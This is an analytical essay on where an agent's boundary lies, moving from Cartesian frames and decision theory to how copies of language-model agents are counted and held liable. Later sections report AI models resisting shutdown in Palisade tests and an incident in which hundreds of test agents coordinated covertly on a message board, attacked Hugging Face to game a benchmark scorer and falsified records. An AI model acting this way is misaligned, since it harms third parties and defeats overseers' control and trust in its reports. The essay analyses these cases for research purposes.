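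## Whether the boundary is a fact or a choice of description

The causal tests for agency gave different counts of agents depending on whether the modeller had merged the machines' outputs beforehand. Some researchers conclude from difficulties like this that an agent's boundary is only a choice of description. Others think some systems have boundaries of their own, which a good description should match. Comparing these views is easier with a notation that shows exactly what changes when a machine is counted as part of the environment instead of the agent.

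### Two bits and a movable line

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides such a notation. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a table that gives the resulting world for each pair of options. It resembles the matrix of an ordinary decision problem, but the same situation has many frames, one for each way of dividing it into agent and environment. Within a frame, the agent can choose any of its options, whichever option the environment takes.

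Suppose machines A and B each output one bit, and let 01 stand for the world in which A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. If A is the agent and B is the environment, the frame is

| | B outputs 0 | B outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A outputs 0** | 00 | 01 |
| **A outputs 1** | 10 | 11 |

If both machines are the agent, the frame has four rows (00, 01, 10 and 11) and a single column, because the environment determines nothing.

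Garrabrant (2020), in slides also titled *Cartesian Frames*, defines what an agent can bring about in such a table. An agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true. It can prevent the fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is false, and it controls the fact if it can do both. The pair controls whether the bits are equal, since it can choose 00 or 01. A alone can neither ensure nor prevent equal bits, because each of its rows contains one world where they match and one where they differ. A controls only its own bit. In the tray example, A can prevent "both machines lift" by holding, but only the pair can ensure it.

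Now suppose B must copy A. The worlds 01 and 10 can no longer occur, so the table above is no longer valid, because it needs a world for every combination of row and column. "B outputs 1" is not something the environment can do independently of A's choice. The environment has one option left, "copy A", and the frame becomes

| | B copies A |
|---|---|
| **A outputs 0** | 00 |
| **A outputs 1** | 11 |

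A can now ensure that the bits are equal, but it can't prevent them from being equal, so it doesn't control whether they are. It does control whether both bits are 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues define operations that turn one of these tables into another. "Externalising" moves part of the agent into the environment. Externalising B groups the pair's four rows by A's bit. The new agent chooses a group, and the new environment chooses one row from each group in advance. The environment's four possible choices are the four rules by which B could respond to A: always 0, always 1, copy, and reverse. "Assuming" then deletes columns, and if only "copy" remains, the result is the frame in which B must copy A. "Internalising" moves part of the environment into the agent.

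One can get the same table without moving B. If the pair commits to matching bits, it keeps rows 00 and 11 and gives up the other two. The result is the frame of A with an obedient neighbour, except that the rows have different labels. The table alone therefore doesn't show whether it describes one machine or two.

Two agents can also be combined into a team. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's first post on the subject, describes this combination, called a "tensor", as an agent that can accomplish anything the two could accomplish together. Combining A's frame with B's gives the table with four rows. Garrabrant and colleagues call A a subagent of the pair, and they use the same word for an agent that has given up some of its options by making a commitment. They prove that any subagent can be obtained from the larger agent in two steps, first by having the larger agent make a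 commitment and then by moving part of that agent into the environment.

Messages change the table too. In Garrabrant's definition, an agent can observe a fact if it can carry out every policy that depends on that fact. If B sends its bit to A before A acts, A gains two rows, "match B" and "differ from B". A can then control whether the bits are equal, although B is still part of the environment. So what A can bring about depends on who receives which information as well as on the boundary.

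The formalism takes the agent's options as given. The team table includes 01 and 10 even if nothing could coordinate the machines to produce them. Identical copies with the same inputs, for example, could not produce either one. The formalism has no probabilities yet, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as future work, so it can't express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. It also has no rule for choosing between the frame for A and the frame for the pair.

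### The argument that agency depends on a reference frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something is an agent always depends on a "reference frame", a set of choices that an observer makes, of which the boundary is only one. The paper starts from a four-part definition based on work by Barandiaran and others. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that each part requires a separate choice.

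One example of the boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person and the stick they are holding may count as one system or two, depending on what the person is doing.

A system is the source of an action, roughly, if it produces the action instead of being moved by something else. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its own collapse. Making this distinction precise requires a causal model, so what counts as the source depends on which variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

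An observer can too easily attribute goals to a system. The observer can say that a broken thermostat which always gives the same setting has the goal of giving that setting, and a constant utility function fits even the behaviour of a rock. Deciding which goals are meaningful therefore requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

Adaptation raises a similar difficulty. A policy that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the policy does.

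These arguments show that an observer has to make choices, but they are less convincing as evidence that the choices are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues call them. For example, someone who thinks the broken thermostat is trying to keep the room comfortable will wrongly expect it to respond to a cold day. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that one might select frames by how well they predict or explain, but they leave open which principle to use. They also say they have neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof of their claim.

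In physics, the velocity of a train depends on the reference frame, but exact rules convert it from one frame to another, and observers who disagree about velocities still agree about whether two trains collide. Agency has no such rules yet, though the operations on Cartesian frames might supply some of them for the boundary, since they turn the table for the pair into a definite table for A.

Abel and colleagues concede that the boundary may differ in kind from the other three choices, because it picks out which system one is asking about. For the machines at the tray, "The pair can ensure that both lift" and "A cannot ensure that both lift" are both true. They describe different systems, and once it is clear which system each sentence is about, its truth does not depend on anyone's perspective.

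### A boundary that changes the theory but not the behaviour

One argument that the boundary is a choice of description comes from *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019). A program that learns to play a video game usually shrinks the screen image before passing it to a neural network. One can count the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player. Reinforcement learning theory relies heavily on the optimal value function, which gives the best total future reward available after each action in each state. The program runs the same way wherever the boundary is drawn, but this function generally changes, because the state is the reduced image in the first case and the full image in the second.

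Jiang's smallest example has two situations that occur equally often. The only available action earns a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The learner cannot tell the situations apart and always predicts 0.5. If they count as different states of the environment, the correct values are 1 and 0, so the learner is wrong every time. If the step that blurs them together counts as part of the environment, there is only one state, whose reward is random with an average of 0.5, and the learner is exactly right.

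The learner earns an average reward of 0.5 under either boundary, but a standard theorem guarantees that much only under the second. Under the first, the theorem has to allow for the learner's apparent error, so it guarantees only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is uninformative because rewards are never negative. Jiang solves this by proving guarantees that use only quantities that stay the same wherever one draws the boundary.

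Suppose machine B only shrinks images and sends them to machine A. If nobody can change B's program, A behaves the same whether or not B counts as part of the agent. In the two-bit example, B had more than one option, so moving it across the boundary added rows or columns to the table. B would also have more than one option here if an engineer could reprogram it to send sharper images. The best policy for the two machines together might then be better than anything A could do with B unchanged.

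### The search for borders in the system itself

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence. They object that it makes agency a property of perspective instead of a property of the system, so that agency could no longer be an objective feature of anything. They make this point only in a footnote. Their main proposal is a condition that every agent must meet and that researchers could measure. It sorts systems into three classes:

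- **Class I** systems react without memory. The output is R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where I is the input, ε is noise, and the factor α may drift over time but never depends on the input.
- **Class II** systems have internal states, so past inputs can affect the response, but the rule that transforms inputs into outputs stays the same.
- **Class III** systems change that rule as a result of their own activity.

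Kagan and colleagues hold that only systems in Class III can be agents, though being in that class is not enough.

Suppose machine A runs a program with adjustable settings, while machine B monitors A's results and adjusts those settings. The pair meets the condition because it changes its own rule, but A alone does not, since B makes the changes. Both results are objective, but each requires first deciding which signals count as inputs and outputs, which means drawing the boundary. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its surroundings is fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another.

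How a device is classified can also depend on how it is described. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I, where you should be able to work out the input from the output, apart from noise. But when the heater is on, you know only that the temperature is below some threshold. The thermostat therefore fits the definition only if its input is described as "below the threshold" rather than as the temperature. They also list "bang-bang" thermostats, which likewise switch fully on or off, under Class II. This is some evidence for Abel and colleagues' view, since even a measure meant to be objective seems to require choosing the variables first.

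Larissa Albantakis, Bjørn Juel, William Marshall and colleagues take a more ambitious approach that draws on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. *When is an action caused from within?* suggests that an agent might be an open physical system that defines and maintains its own stable causal borders and whose actions originate causally within it. According to the paper, Marshall and colleagues showed in 2017 that the same causal principles can identify the borders of highly integrated groups of nodes inside larger networks. If this works, an agent's border would depend on how its parts affect each other, and an observer would discover it instead of choosing it.

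The study examines the second feature, the origin of actions, in "animats", simulated creatures controlled by networks of at most eight on/off nodes (two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes). For each movement, the researchers looked for the earlier states that caused it and measured the strength of each cause in bits, based on how much more likely the movement made that earlier state. A combination of motor states has its own cause only if it gives more information about the earlier state than the separate motor states do. In one movement to the right, for example, the cause of one motor's state had a strength of 1.415 bits, the cause of the other's had a strength of 0.415 bits, and the combination added a further 0.415 bits.

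The animats evolved for 30,000 generations to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. There were 50 populations in each of three conditions: an easier task with two sensors, the same task with one sensor, and a harder task with two sensors. When the researchers traced the causes of movements back up to 15 steps, the chains were stronger, longer and more complex in the two more demanding conditions. This fits the greater need for memory in those conditions. Hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the causes only in animats with one sensor, which had to make up for the missing information. The immediate causes, by contrast, were spread over more nodes in the harder task.

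Only 11 of the 50 one-sensor populations succeeded in at least 80% of trials, compared with 49 and 48 in the other conditions. The researchers based their main comparisons on those 11. Because they also fixed each animat's nodes in advance, their results show how to measure the extent to which an action's causes lie inside a given border, but not whether systems determine their own borders.

If the machines at the tray exchange no messages, neither affects the other, so no border based on integration could enclose both. Their joint output also has no cause of its own, because we can learn nothing more about their earlier states from the fact that both lift than from the two outputs taken separately. The same is true if both machines just copy an incoming message, since we can infer the message from either output alone. Yet identical copies at the tray do better if they choose as a single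 agent, so causal borders may be real without matching the boundary that a decision requires.

### One interface and three models

Even people who agree on the boundary may disagree about what they are modelling. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) fixes which signals are actions and which are observations, then distinguishes three models. A model of the environment predicts observations for any sequence of actions. A model of the agent predicts actions for any sequence of observations. A model of the coupled system predicts the actions and observations that actually occur when the two interact. In each model, two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions.

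In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and action 1 holds it unchanged. After each action, the agent receives a reading of the bit, which is wrong with probability η. The agent is a controller with three memory states. It resets the bit, holds it once, and holds it a second time if the reading after the first hold is 1. Then it resets the bit again.

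Suppose η is 0.1. After a reset and a reading of 1, the probability that the hidden bit is 1 is 0.9. If the agent holds the bit and gets another 1, the probability rises to about 0.988, and a third 1 raises it to about 0.999. Each further reading of 1 multiplies the odds by nine, so the probability never stops rising. Each probability leads to a different prediction for the next reading, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states.

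This controller never holds the bit more than twice in a row. The coupled system therefore has only five states:

- the controller is about to reset the bit;
- it is about to hold for the first time, and the bit is 1 with probability 0.9;
- it is about to hold for the first time, and the bit is 1 with probability 0.1;
- it is about to hold for the second time, and the bit is 1 with probability about 0.988;
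- it is about to hold for the second time, and the bit is 1 with probability 0.5, because its last two readings disagreed.

Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted model of the environment, which covers only actions that the controller might take. After any other action, the model outputs an error symbol and stays in an error state from then on.

| Model | What it predicts | States in the example |
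|---|---|---|
| Environment | Observations, for any actions | Infinitely many |
| Agent | Actions, for any observations | 3 |
| Coupled whole | What the two actually do together | 5 |
| Restricted environment | Observations, for actions the controller might take | 6, including the error state |

It has been proven that the restricted model can always be derived from the model of the coupled whole, but there is no such general derivation for the unrestricted model. Even a perfect description of what a system does may therefore leave out what its environment would do if the system acted differently.

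This limits how far one can avoid the boundary by modelling everything together. To decide whether the controller should hold the bit in a case where it normally resets it, one has to know what would happen if it did. The coupled model assigns this no probability, and the restricted model returns an error. An intervention on an action node concerns exactly this kind of case.

The same applies if A is the controller and B contains the hidden bit. An engineer who wants to predict the traffic between the machines can use the five-state model without deciding which machine is the agent. But to replace A's program, the engineer needs a model of how B would respond to actions A has never taken, which requires separating A from B.

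### Scoring the initial program

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), propose drawing the boundary between agent and environment only at the first moment. They start from the textbook model and change it in two steps. First, they let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code and memory, while a separate computer still runs the code. Then they remove the separate computer, and the environment runs the code too. The agent can then be damaged or destroyed, and it has only as much computing power as the environment provides.

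What remains for a designer to choose is an initial program π₁, of at most a certain length, to place in the world. The best program is the one with the highest value, where the value of a history up to step t − 1 is

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) [γ_t u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)]

The sum runs over every possible π_t, where ρ gives the probability of each, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight given to step t. After the start, π_t need not be the agent's program in any ordinary sense. It represents whatever part of the world the utility depends on, which could be the whole world.

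Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The initial program is a square of cells, and the utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy it. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and they write that the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear" once the two interact. Neither the drift nor the blurring affects the score, which depends only on how long the heart survives.

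In the tray example, an engineer who installs the same program on both machines can directly compare the results of different programs and choose one that lifts the tray. If the program later copies itself to a third machine, nobody needs to decide whether the copy is part of the agent, because the score already includes any effect the copy has on the tray.

However, the choice of which bits the engineer can set still draws a boundary. Suppose B already runs other software, which lifts with probability 0.25, and the engineer can write only to A. The best program for A is then one that holds, as in the machine-level decision. Orseau and Ring replace the question "where does the agent end?" with "what can the designer write?", which is usually easier to answer.

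Orseau and Ring's approach also gives no guidance for a machine that is already running. They say that the only real choice belongs to whoever defines the initial program, and they leave open which part of the later computation is the agent. They admit that little is known about ρ, which stands for the universe, and that hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. No program does well in every environment, because for any program one can describe an environment that rewards every program except that one.

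### When the choice of boundary changes a decision

Cartesian frames provide a test for when a change of boundary makes no difference. If two rows of a table give the same worlds in every column, they are the same option for practical purposes and can be merged. Identical columns can be merged too. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two frames as equivalent if they are the same after all such merging.

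Suppose only A's bit matters, so the possible worlds are "A outputs 0" and "A outputs 1". The pair's four rows then merge into two, and the two columns in the frame for A alone merge into one. The frames are then the same, so it makes no difference whether B belongs to the agent. But if what matters is whether the bits are equal, the frames stay different. The pair can choose "equal" or "unequal", while for A alone either row can lead to either result, depending on B's bit.

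People who share the same detailed model of both machines will predict the same behaviour, whichever machines they call the agent, but their predictions can differ if they use simpler models. An observer who treats the pair as one rational agent expects both machines to lift. Another, who treats them as two causal decision theorists that each give the other a 0.25 chance of lifting, expects both to hold. Watching the tray would show that at least one observer is wrong. A boundary can therefore lead to wrong predictions even if no boundary is uniquely correct. Tests of whether a single-agent model is a valid causal abstraction of a group rely on the same idea.

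Two engineers who can reprogram the same two machines and want the same result should install the same software, even if they disagree about whether the machines are really one agent. Their choice should depend on which outputs they can set and what those outputs will cause. An engineer who can reprogram only one of the machines should choose differently, because of a physical limit on access that all sides of the dispute can accept.

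Copies that are already deliberating are the hard case. Suppose A and B run the same program on the same readings, exchange no messages, and must each choose whether to lift or hold. Everyone can agree that their outputs will match and that neither output causes the other, but these facts don't determine which decision table A should use. In causal decision theory, each of B's possible outputs has its own column, so the table includes outcomes where A and B act differently. If the choice is treated as the program's, the only outcomes are "both lift" and "both hold". Whether boundaries are objective or relative to a frame doesn't settle which table is right, because the disagreement is about whether A, when it considers acting differently, should suppose that B would act differently too.

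## Counting agents and attributing actions in present AI systems

Companies now run thousands of copies of one language model at once and let them use tools, exchange messages and start more copies. When such a group causes harm, anyone who wants to respond has to decide which outputs belong to which agent. These systems also provide some evidence on whether copies of the same program act alike.

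### How a language-model agent is spread out

Counting chips or data centres does not help in counting AI agents. A language model's weights often take up more memory than one chip has, so the operator divides them among several chips, and each does part of the calculation for every word. The same chips usually serve many conversations at once. A user's next message may go to different chips, because the saved text of the conversation contains what the model needs to continue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs*, an article on law and AI identity, that a single conversation may run on a changing set of chips in data centres on several continents.

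A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a separate program, the runtime, which turns some of that text into actions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop:

1. The runtime assembles a prompt from the user's goal, descriptions of the available tools and any saved notes.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool.
3. The runtime interprets the request and runs the tool, within the permissions it enforces.
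4. The runtime adds the result to the prompt, and the loop repeats until a stopping rule ends it.

The "cut" is the line between the model and the runtime. It resembles the narrow textbook channel between agent and environment, but some of what is on the runtime's side would ordinarily count as part of the agent. The runtime stores the memory and controls when to stop and whether to retry a failed step. The model can take these settings into account only if the runtime writes them into the prompt. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also reports that small changes to the format of prompts or memory can change behaviour substantially even when the task stays the same, so two copies of the same weights may act differently under different runtimes.

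Designers can move the boundary between agent and environment by training a model to handle more of its own memory and planning, or by leaving more of the control to people and fixed rules. A boundary that suits one product may therefore not suit another.

In many systems, a main instance divides a task and starts other instances to do the parts, each with its own prompt. The developer of Kimi K2.5, whose announcement Arbel and colleagues cite, says the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task.

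### One booking and five ways to count

Suppose a user asks an assistant on Monday to book one hotel room. The main instance starts three helpers to search different sites. Two of them run the same model as the main instance, and the third runs a cheaper one. One helper finds a suitable room and writes one request to book it. The site is slow to confirm, so the runtime treats the request as failed and sends it again, and the user ends up with two rooms. When the user returns on Tuesday to complain, the service loads Monday's saved conversation into a new instance.

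| What counts as an agent | Number of agents | What counts as the action |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | 2 | A way of responding, in this and every other conversation |
| An instance | 5 | The text that one running copy writes |
| A conversation | 4 | The text that one thread produces over both days |
| A conversation with its runtime, tools and memory | 4 | The requests that reach the site, including the repeated one |
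| The whole group | 1 | Everything the group does for the user |

If each instance is an agent, Tuesday's agent booked nothing, although it has the full record of Monday's conversation. If each conversation is an agent, the agent that receives the complaint also started the helpers. The third and fourth rows have the same number of agents but different actions for them, so people can agree on how many agents there are and still disagree about what each one did.

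The choice also affects which options a decision theory compares. Suppose having a room is worth 400 to the user, a second room adds nothing, and each booking costs 150. If the agent is the helper's model alone, it can write the request, which leads to two bookings and is worth 400 − 300 = 100, or not write it, which is worth 0. It should write the request, and the second booking is bad luck caused by the environment. If the agent includes the runtime, it has a third option, sending the request only once, which is worth 400 − 150 = 250, so sending it twice was a mistake.

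If we treat the weights as the agent, the action is much broader. A developer who retrains the model to handle bookings differently changes what it does for every user. A program-level decision on this prompt would directly affect far fewer instances, since few others will have exactly the same prompt. Similar prompts raise the problem of near-copies again.

### Models that are told the other player is similar

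Treating all instances of a model as one agent would be easier to justify if they took their similarity into account when making choices. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests whether nine models change their choices in games, including a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, when given a score for how similar the other player is. In the standard dilemma, without the score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The paper reports that models given a score switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity, although the effect varied drastically between models.

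An evidential calculation could put the switch in that range, since the break-even point with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs is a 75% chance of matching actions. But the threshold depends on the payoffs, and a similarity score is not necessarily the probability that two players will act alike. Merely mentioning similarity also had an effect, as Gemini, Grok and one of the Qwen models cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

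Cooperation became much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players. This need not mean that the models were confused. Suppose each player has 1 unit to keep or put into a pot, and the pot grows by half before the players share it equally. Let s be the probability that each other player makes the same choice as you. With n players, contributing changes your expected payoff, on an evidential calculation, by

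(1.5/n) × [1 + (n − 1)(2s − 1)] − 1

This is positive when s is above about 0.67 with two players, or above about 0.81 with ten. An evidential reasoner would therefore need more similarity in a larger group, at least with these payoffs.

The experiment tested reported similarity, so it doesn't show how closely two actual copies would match. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that each copy chooses as though its decision settled what both do, because two instances of a model that always defects match perfectly without choosing that way.

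Arbel and colleagues also cite Palisade Research's tests of whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when asked to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the models were also told that the shutdown would be permanent, which might explain the change by itself.

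### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. OpenAI published its own report, but METR did not see it beforehand or check its claims.

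OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, and intended them to work in isolation. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the required way. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board. Between July 8 and July 13, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, roughly 95% of the attackers were instances of one internal research model and 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. There were therefore about 700 attackers if we count instances, two if we count sets of weights, or one if the group as a whole was an agent.

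Some of the evidence suggests a single organised group. The agents with impossible tasks all had the same goal of finding a general way to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. While one coordinator was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it. When the first results from Hugging Face appeared, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. METR also believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

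Other details point to many agents. The agents chose separate names, had separate tasks and expected separate scores. They developed signals for claiming ownership of work, vetoing a plan or telling others to stop, though these sometimes failed to prevent conflicts. Even two agents with the same task were not interchangeable, because they took on different roles. One started the board. The other arrived about ten hours later, chose a name to distinguish itself and became the coordinator.

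Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for what they called the "collective". This is the strongest apparent evidence of unity, but these volunteers had little to lose. The coordinator often had recruiters look for agents with little of their budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it faced "NO scoring value loss", because the agent had already seen an answer improperly and believed that the scorer would disqualify it. The volunteers' help suggests some concern for the others or a habit of following requests, and separate agents could have either. The recruiters' pressure is also evidence that they expected the agents to care about their own scores.

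Agents can also work on a shared project without sharing a goal. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, so an agent that cared only about its own score had reason to work on finding one.

The high rate of participation has at least two possible explanations. Instances of the same model may share a disposition to join such an attack, or the messages may have persuaded them. There is some evidence for each. Several researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, which suggests a disposition that appears in many separate runs. But the agents also gave each other assignments, which they may have taken as instructions, and one researcher said that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings.

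To separate these explanations, researchers could give new instances the same situation with different messages, or change what each agent gained from success. The causal tests for collective agency also rely on such experiments. METR could not run them on the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after the runs of all the attack coordinators METR had identified ended around the start of July 12. This apparent natural experiment doesn't show how much the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary participants stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little of use about the scorer.

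METR traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimates that its transcripts cover the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. It is therefore usually possible to find out which instance wrote a message, but harder to find out why. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them, and it warns that their summaries may exaggerate how well the agents on the board coordinated. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests.

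Part of the agents' memory was on the board. A reset could return an agent to an earlier state, but the messages it had written remained for it and the others to read. A boundary around one instance leaves that memory in the environment, where hundreds of other agents could add to it. If the boundary includes the board, it is hard to justify excluding the agents that wrote on it.

Attribution also depends on which hypothetical change one considers. If one ordinary participant had refused, the attack would probably have gone ahead, just as a vote among many machines usually has the same result without one of them. But if the research model had been disposed to refuse, most of the attackers would not have taken part. This is a reason for a developer to change the weights or the means of communication, even if the 700 instances were separate agents.

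### Counting agents by their goals

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks that a legal system would face when an AI causes harm. Thin identification connects the AI's action to a responsible human or company. Thick identification finds the AI agent itself, meaning a lasting unit that has coherent goals and would respond to a penalty. In the Hugging Face case, thin identification is fairly easy, since OpenAI was running the agents. The dispute over whether they were one agent or many concerns thick identification.

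They argue that thin identification is not enough, because people delegate to AI agents to avoid supervising every decision. An owner may take reasonable care and still have no practical way to prevent an agent from causing harm. If the agent pursues goals and responds to incentives, a penalty that makes its goals harder to achieve could deter it directly.

A penalty deters wrongdoing only if it falls on the right unit. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her, so the law has to treat them as two agents. Suppose instead that each twin is satisfied as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, or give Betty her money before a court can seize it. To deter this pair, the law has to penalise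 both, as if they were one agent.

On this view, one should count AI agents by finding which instances share goals, whatever weights or hardware they use. Even exact copies may not share goals. An instance that wants the user to receive help is satisfied if its copy provides it, but one that wants to be the helper itself has what Arbel and colleagues call an indexical goal. It competes with its copy, like the copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma that each care about their own payoff. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of goal an instance has, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

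Their proposal is meant to work without anyone first solving this problem. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. The owner would give a secret digital key to one or more AI managers, which could issue limited permissions to other instances. One instance might be allowed to view settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A public registry would record who owns the A-corp and let a bank or seller check each permission. The law would treat an action as the A-corp's only if it carried a valid signature.

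This rule determines which actions belong to the agent, a question a decision theorist has to settle by modelling. The signed transaction is the A-corp's action, much as a request becomes the purchasing program's action once three of its five replicas have recorded it. If the assistant in the hotel example belonged to an A-corp, both bookings would be the A-corp's actions, whether the model or the runtime caused the second one.

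Arbel and colleagues argue that thick identity follows from ownership of resources. AIs need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so a manager has reason to give broad control only to instances that share its goals, though it can still hire others for narrow tasks. If it gives control to an instance with different goals, the two may race to spend the A-corp's money, and the A-corp will fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive to behave like single agents with coherent goals, even if nobody knows how many instances each contains.

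Some object that AIs are only tools, and that penalties work on people because people have desires and fears, which software lacks. Arbel and colleagues answer that their argument depends only on how an AI behaves. An AI planning a poetry reading picks a venue, resolves scheduling conflicts that no human has considered, and changes its plans when costs change. A fine can change which plan best serves its goal even if the AI isn't conscious. This answer is reasonable for systems that consistently pursue a goal across many tasks, but less convincing for an instance that runs for ten minutes and has no use for money afterwards.

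Limited liability raises another difficulty, since the owners of an A-corp would normally lose only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could still hold owners personally liable for fraud, for giving the A-corp too little capital, or for ordering the harmful act. They also think limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, and are willing to change the rule if it works badly.

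AIs might also create a separate A-corp for every instance, which would bring back the original confusion. Registration and capital requirements would make this costly, and dividing an operation into thousands of companies would make it harder to run. Arbel and colleagues don't expect everyone to adopt the system voluntarily, because accident victims can't check credentials beforehand and some buyers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They therefore think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through registered A-corps when they deal with the public.

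The Hugging Face incident suggests a further problem. The coordinator influenced other agents by sending messages and had no legal authority over them. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to many different A-corps, an instance that carried out an assignment would have signed the harmful action, while the coordinator that proposed it might have signed nothing. Existing conspiracy law might cover the coordinator, but investigators would have to reconstruct who influenced whom, and they could not do that from the signatures alone. Market selection would also be slow, because it removes badly organised A-corps only after they have lost their money and possibly done serious harm.

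### Copied memory and the authority to continue

Arbel and colleagues leave it to an A-corp's managers to decide which instances may act for it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, consider a related engineering problem, which is how one agent can continue when its owner replaces the model or moves it to another computer. They define the lasting part of an agent as

P = (I, M, B)

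where I is a record of its identity, such as its name, values and relationships, M is its private memory and unfinished work, and B is its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The language model, the program that calls it and the host computer are replaceable. So are the chat accounts through which people reach the agent.

This puts the language model outside the lasting agent, whereas *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes it as the core of an agent. The two accounts are about different things. The model largely determines what the system can do now, but the saved records let a user keep dealing with the same assistant after the developer has retired that model.

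The records are not sufficient either. If someone copies them to two servers, both copies have the same name and memories and may both try to finish the same job. Zhao and Zhao therefore also require a traceable history and the authority to continue. They write, "Copying memory does not copy authority." When the agent moves, the old copy stops accepting work and the system increases an authority number. The new copy loads the saved state, passes a series of checks and resumes under the higher number. The software then rejects actions that carry the old number. Any other copy that still exists counts as a replica or a descendant, not as the agent's sole continuation.

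Majority rule does something similar when a network splits, since it allows at most one group of replicas to continue. Zhao and Zhao's system has no vote. If a move fails and the owner wants to restart the old copy, a person has to confirm that the new one isn't active. The scheme also assumes that the copies cooperate and that outside services enforce the authority number or work through software that does. A malicious copy with its own working passwords could continue to act.

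Zhao and Zhao tested the design on a small scale. One agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory and 22 past task numbers survived. In a supervised study, five round trips between two different setups and five comparison runs without a move all succeeded at the first attempt. When the researchers killed a worker partway through another run, the task recovered and the system rejected a reply to the abandoned request. The tasks were simple arithmetic, and a human operator passed messages between the systems. The tests show that the records and unfinished work can survive a move, but not that the agent behaves the same afterwards.

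The two accounts can count the same system differently. If an owner replaces an assistant's model but keeps its records and authority, Zhao and Zhao count it as the same agent. Arbel and colleagues do so only if its goals have survived, and a new model with the same memories might pursue different ones. If the owner instead makes an unauthorised copy that has exactly the same goals as the original and no preference about which of them achieves those goals, Arbel and colleagues would treat the pair as one agent, but Zhao and Zhao would recognise only the original as the authorised continuation.

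Authority also doesn't determine what a copy should suppose when it deliberates. Both copies of the assistant might receive the same request for a hotel room and run the same deterministic program. If the program outputs "book", both copies write a booking request. An authority check lets only one request take effect, so the user gets one room instead of two. The check changes the consequences of the program's output, but the two copies' outputs match with or without it.
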